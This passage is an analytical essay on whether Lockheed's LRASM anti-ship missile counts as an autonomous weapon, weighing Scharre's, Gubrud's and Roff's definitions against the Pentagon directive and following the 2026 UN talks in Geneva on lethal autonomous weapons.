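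In the video, a satellite finds a group of enemy warships and sends their location to an American destroyer. A sailor sees the ships on a console and presses a button, which launches two missiles at the group's cruiser. A fighter jet launches a third at an enemy destroyer in the same group. The missiles stay in contact with the ship that launched them until they reach an area without communications or GPS. From there they follow their planned route and detour twice around a threat nobody had planned for.

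The video then shows the five numbered contacts that one missile's sensors detect. A large area of uncertainty surrounds all five, then shrinks until it holds only three. Scharre notes that the video doesn't explain how the missile does this. The missile scans the contacts and settles on number 24, and the caption reads "Criteria match". The missiles drop to just above the water, check their targets one last time and hit two ships.

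Scharre considers the launch the most important moment. The crews fired at a particular cruiser and destroyer that people had already identified and tracked by satellite. Contact 24 was the ship they had chosen, and the sensors only confirmed it. The missile still wasn't authorized to attack anything else after it lost contact with the crew.

He adds that the missile is only one part of a weapon system, which also includes the satellite, the launching ship or aircraft, and the person who fires. The system as a whole has a human in the loop.

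Counting the sailor as part of the system supports Scharre's defence less than it seems to, because almost any weapon has a person somewhere in the system if the boundary is wide enough. Scharre recognises this elsewhere in the book, where he writes that human involvement at some stage doesn't change the significance of a weapon that can complete an attack by itself. He counts the Harpy as fully autonomous even though a person launches it. Including the sailor helps his argument only if the sailor chose the particular ship, and his evidence for that is the video.

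### How much the video proves

Lockheed scripted the video around a mission in which the crew had excellent information. The video does not rule out a different mission, in which a crew gives the missile a stretch of sea and a description of a class of warship. The 2013 trade report about firing at specific types of ship suggests this may be possible. The phrase "criteria match" is also ambiguous, because the criteria could describe one particular cruiser or every cruiser of its class. If the enemy group has only one cruiser, either description would lead the missile to contact 24.

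Scharre was more careful about another DARPA programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments (CODE), meant to let groups of drones work together with little communication. In one CODE video, a person approved every attack. In another, the drones went after an unexpected target under a commander's supervision, without further permission. Scharre compared the two videos with DARPA's written descriptions and concluded that CODE left room for autonomous weapons. For LRASM he had one video and some marketing text. By the standard he applied to CODE, he could conclude from the video that the missile doesn't choose its target in the scenario shown, but not that it never does.

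Mabbett's statement that the testers had specified which ship the missile should hit also supports Scharre, and it doesn't depend on the video. Scharre also argues that crews don't want to waste expensive missiles by firing them where there may be nothing to hit. He compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM is in the air for only about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless the crew fires it at a known radar, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours.

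LRASM is somewhere in between. It flies for perhaps 20 to 50 minutes and presumably spends most of that time getting to the target area. Its crews have good reason to make sure a target is there before they fire. But if they know several enemy warships are in the area and don't mind which one they sink, they waste nothing by letting the missile choose.

### The missile the Navy didn't want to fire

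From 1982 to 1994, the US Navy had a missile in service that could hunt for ships by itself. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) was designed to fly over the horizon to where Soviet ships might be, search for their radar signals and attack a ship if it found one. The Navy never fired it in combat. Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon.

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on TASM in the 1980s, told Scharre why it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The missile could fly further than its own ship's sensors could reach, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the enemy first. By the time the missile arrived, the enemy ship could have moved. TASM could search for it, but it couldn't reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship in the way.

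Scharre distinguishes the two missiles by arguing that crews could launch TASM at places where enemy ships might be, while the crews in the LRASM video launched at ships they had identified. McGrath's account makes the missiles look more alike. He described a situation in which an aircraft had detected an enemy ship and the missile searched to find that ship again. He also said he would have wanted to know that something was there before firing. A crew that used TASM this way had chosen a ship, much as the sailor in the video did.

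So Scharre seems to classify TASM by what it could do, and LRASM by how one crew used it. Judged by use, TASM was semi-autonomous whenever its crew fired it at a known ship. LRASM is autonomous, judged by ability, if its software will accept "any warship" as a target, but the public record doesn't settle whether it will.

LRASM's better sensors make the question more pressing. The Navy was reluctant to fire TASM because it might hit a merchant ship, and LRASM's designers set out to reduce that risk. If they succeeded, the Navy would be much more tempted than it was in the 1980s to order a missile to hunt for any warship in an area.

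### Gubrud's and Roff's objections

Gubrud would object even if every LRASM mission looked like the video. In his 2015 reply to Scharre and Michael Horowitz, he argued that recognising a ship is itself a decision. The missile receives radar signals and an infrared image. Both vary with the angle of view, and bad weather or enemy countermeasures can degrade them. The missile's computers compare them with a database to produce a score, and the missile attacks if the score is above a threshold. The designers can set the threshold high, but if they required complete certainty, the missile would never attack.

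Suppose a wrong ship passes the threshold 2 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. With four other ships nearby, as in the video, the chance that at least one passes is about 8 per cent. With 20, it is about 33 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since LRASM's real error rates are secret. A higher threshold would reduce the risk, but the missile would also reject the right ship more often.

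Gubrud is right that this is a decision in the ordinary engineering sense, but it seems different from choosing whom to attack. If a crew sends the missile after a particular cruiser and it hits the destroyer alongside, anyone who knows the order can tell that it hit the wrong ship. If the order was to sink any warship, the destroyer isn't the wrong ship, because nobody had chosen a particular one. By this test, the crew in Lockheed's video chose the target, although they also accepted some risk that the missile would hit something else.

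Gubrud's second complaint was that the 2012 directive never explained what it means to select a target. He wondered whether a crew could select one by name, type, location, allegiance or behaviour, and how a weapon would choose among several targets if it could attack only some. He suspected that the answers would become more permissive as the technology improved. The Pentagon has since become stricter on one point, because the 2023 text rules out selecting only a type of target.

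Gubrud wrote that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous, provided it wasn't working for an evil computer. The example is better than he let on, because in the film the machine's target is one named woman, and it kills other women with the same name while looking for her.

His alternative definition, which he called "autonomy without mystery", leaves out selection. Under it, any system operating without further human intervention is autonomous, even if it does what people intended, since that only means it hasn't malfunctioned yet. LRASM is clearly autonomous by this definition.

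The researcher Heather Roff had raised a related problem that January, in Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015). She wrote that LRASM could select its own target from a group of potentially valid ones, and that it was unclear who made that decision or how. She also objected that the directive didn't define "operator", which could mean the airman who pushes the button, the commander who orders it, or the programmer who chose the software's training data. If programmers count, a human has selected the targets of nearly every weapon, and armed forces can call anything semi-autonomous. She concluded that the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons made no difference.

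Her own examples show how unclear the line was. She listed the Harpy among weapons that people still considered semi-autonomous, because a human had chosen the kind of target in advance, while Scharre counts it as fully autonomous. A year later, Roff (2016), in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, was still asking what "select" and "intervention" meant in the Pentagon's definition. Still, sending a missile after a ship the crew has been tracking is different from sending it to look for something to sink, even if some cases in between are hard to classify.

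### The reply from Scharre and Horowitz

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), which followed a series of exchanges with Gubrud, proposed definitions based on what the human had decided. It defined an autonomous weapon as one intended to pick out and attack particular targets that no person has decided to attack, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups that a person has decided on. Scharre and Horowitz avoided the word "decision" for anything the weapon does, because they didn't want to get into machine intelligence and free will. They also suggested "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" as clearer names.

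Under these definitions, target-recognition software doesn't make a weapon autonomous as long as it is used to hit a target that a person chose. LRASM, as shown in the video, meets that condition.

Gubrud thought the new wording clarified very little, which was a bit harsh. The 2012 directive had left vague whether a person who launches a weapon at a general class of targets over a wide area has decided on specific targets. Scharre and Horowitz explained that such a person hasn't, and the Pentagon took much the same position when it rewrote the directive in 2023.

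Their main argument against a broader definition relied on the Wren, a German torpedo from the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. If a weapon is autonomous because its seeker finds the target after launch, they wrote, autonomous weapons have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Submarine crews found a ship and aimed the Wren at it before firing, and the seeker then corrected their aim.

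The Wren is a good counterexample to the idea that every homing weapon chooses its target. According to *Army of None*, it sank two of the German submarines that fired it by circling back towards their propellers, and no person or machine had chosen to attack them. But it is a weaker precedent for LRASM. Scharre and Horowitz explain that homing weapons search so briefly and over such a small area that usually only the intended target is in view, whereas Lockheed designed LRASM to find one ship among many after a long flight.

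Gubrud accepted that his definition would cover many existing weapons, but replied, "The fuss is not about the past, it is about the future." He saw old torpedoes as a reason to write exemptions into a treaty.

### One missile, three orders

The definitions are easier to compare if the missile stays the same and only the order changes.

| Order | Directive (2023) | Scharre and Horowitz | Gubrud |
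|---|---|---|---|
| Sink one cruiser that the crew has tracked | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Sink any cruiser in a known group | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Sink any warship in a wide area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Under the directive and the 2015 definitions, an outsider couldn't classify the missile without finding out what the crew firing it knew and intended. Gubrud's definition avoids that problem, but it puts an attack on one tracked cruiser in the same category as a hunt for any warship.

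The hardest case for Scharre is an attack on a known group of targets. Most of the group attacks that he and Horowitz describe involve enough weapons for every target, such as a pilot firing several missiles at several aircraft. But if a crew fires one missile at a group with three cruisers, the missile selects which cruiser to hit, no person has made that choice, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

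This problem gets worse the longer the missile flies. During a 50-minute flight, the group could split up and an unrelated cruiser could sail into the area. The missile may be able to check that a ship is a cruiser, but it's hard to see how it would check that the ship belongs to the group the crew had in mind. It could therefore attack a cruiser the crew never meant to target.

Scharre's defence therefore works well when a crew is after one particular ship. It works less well for a group of ships, and it doesn't cover a wide-area hunt, which Scharre himself would call autonomous.

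### Remedies, and the talks in Geneva

In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz thought a binding ban on autonomous weapons would be premature, and that people should first agree on what such weapons are. They warned that badly drafted rules could outlaw weapons nobody had worried about. They argued that the standards for human control proposed by Gubrud and Asaro's group, if taken literally, would forbid weapons going back to the catapult.

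Gubrud wanted to ban "hunter-killer" weapons like LRASM. Under his treaty, no autonomous system could hunt for a general class of target or decide which targets mattered most. The treaty would list the kinds of autonomous weapon that countries could keep. It could leave out landmines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates, since other treaties address them, and allow automatic defences against incoming munitions if people supervised them and their range was limited. He also suggested exempting older weapons, comparing this to a rule of "No guns allowed, except for antiques".

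For weapons that still need a person's approval, he proposed requiring an accountable operator to act whenever the weapon chose between possible targets, or treated what its sensors detected as the target somebody had selected earlier. An encrypted record would let inspectors check afterwards whether an operator had acted.

LRASM couldn't follow that rule while out of contact, but a slow link might be enough. Discussing CODE, Scharre calculated that 50 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of an old dial-up modem, could carry a fuzzy but recognisable picture every two or three seconds. A person could approve or reject a target from that. An enemy might jam even a slow link, and a missile that transmits pictures could give away its position. Still, when Scharre asked McGrath what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a data link over autonomy. The link planned for LRASM's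 C-3 version could let a person approve targets this way on some missions, if the Navy wanted it.

The UN talks haven't produced a ban or any other binding rule. In 2023, governments asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) shows growing support for using the group's draft as a basis for negotiations. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in favour of this in September 2025, and a year later more than 70 supported it.

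The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. The definition still seems to be disputed, judging by the full title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which ends with "Consensus Without Agreement?" Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

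Negotiations didn't follow. On 21 November, after a week-long conference in Geneva, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed in the final hours. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the delay, and blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Under the treaty's consensus rule, either country could block binding rules again in 2028.
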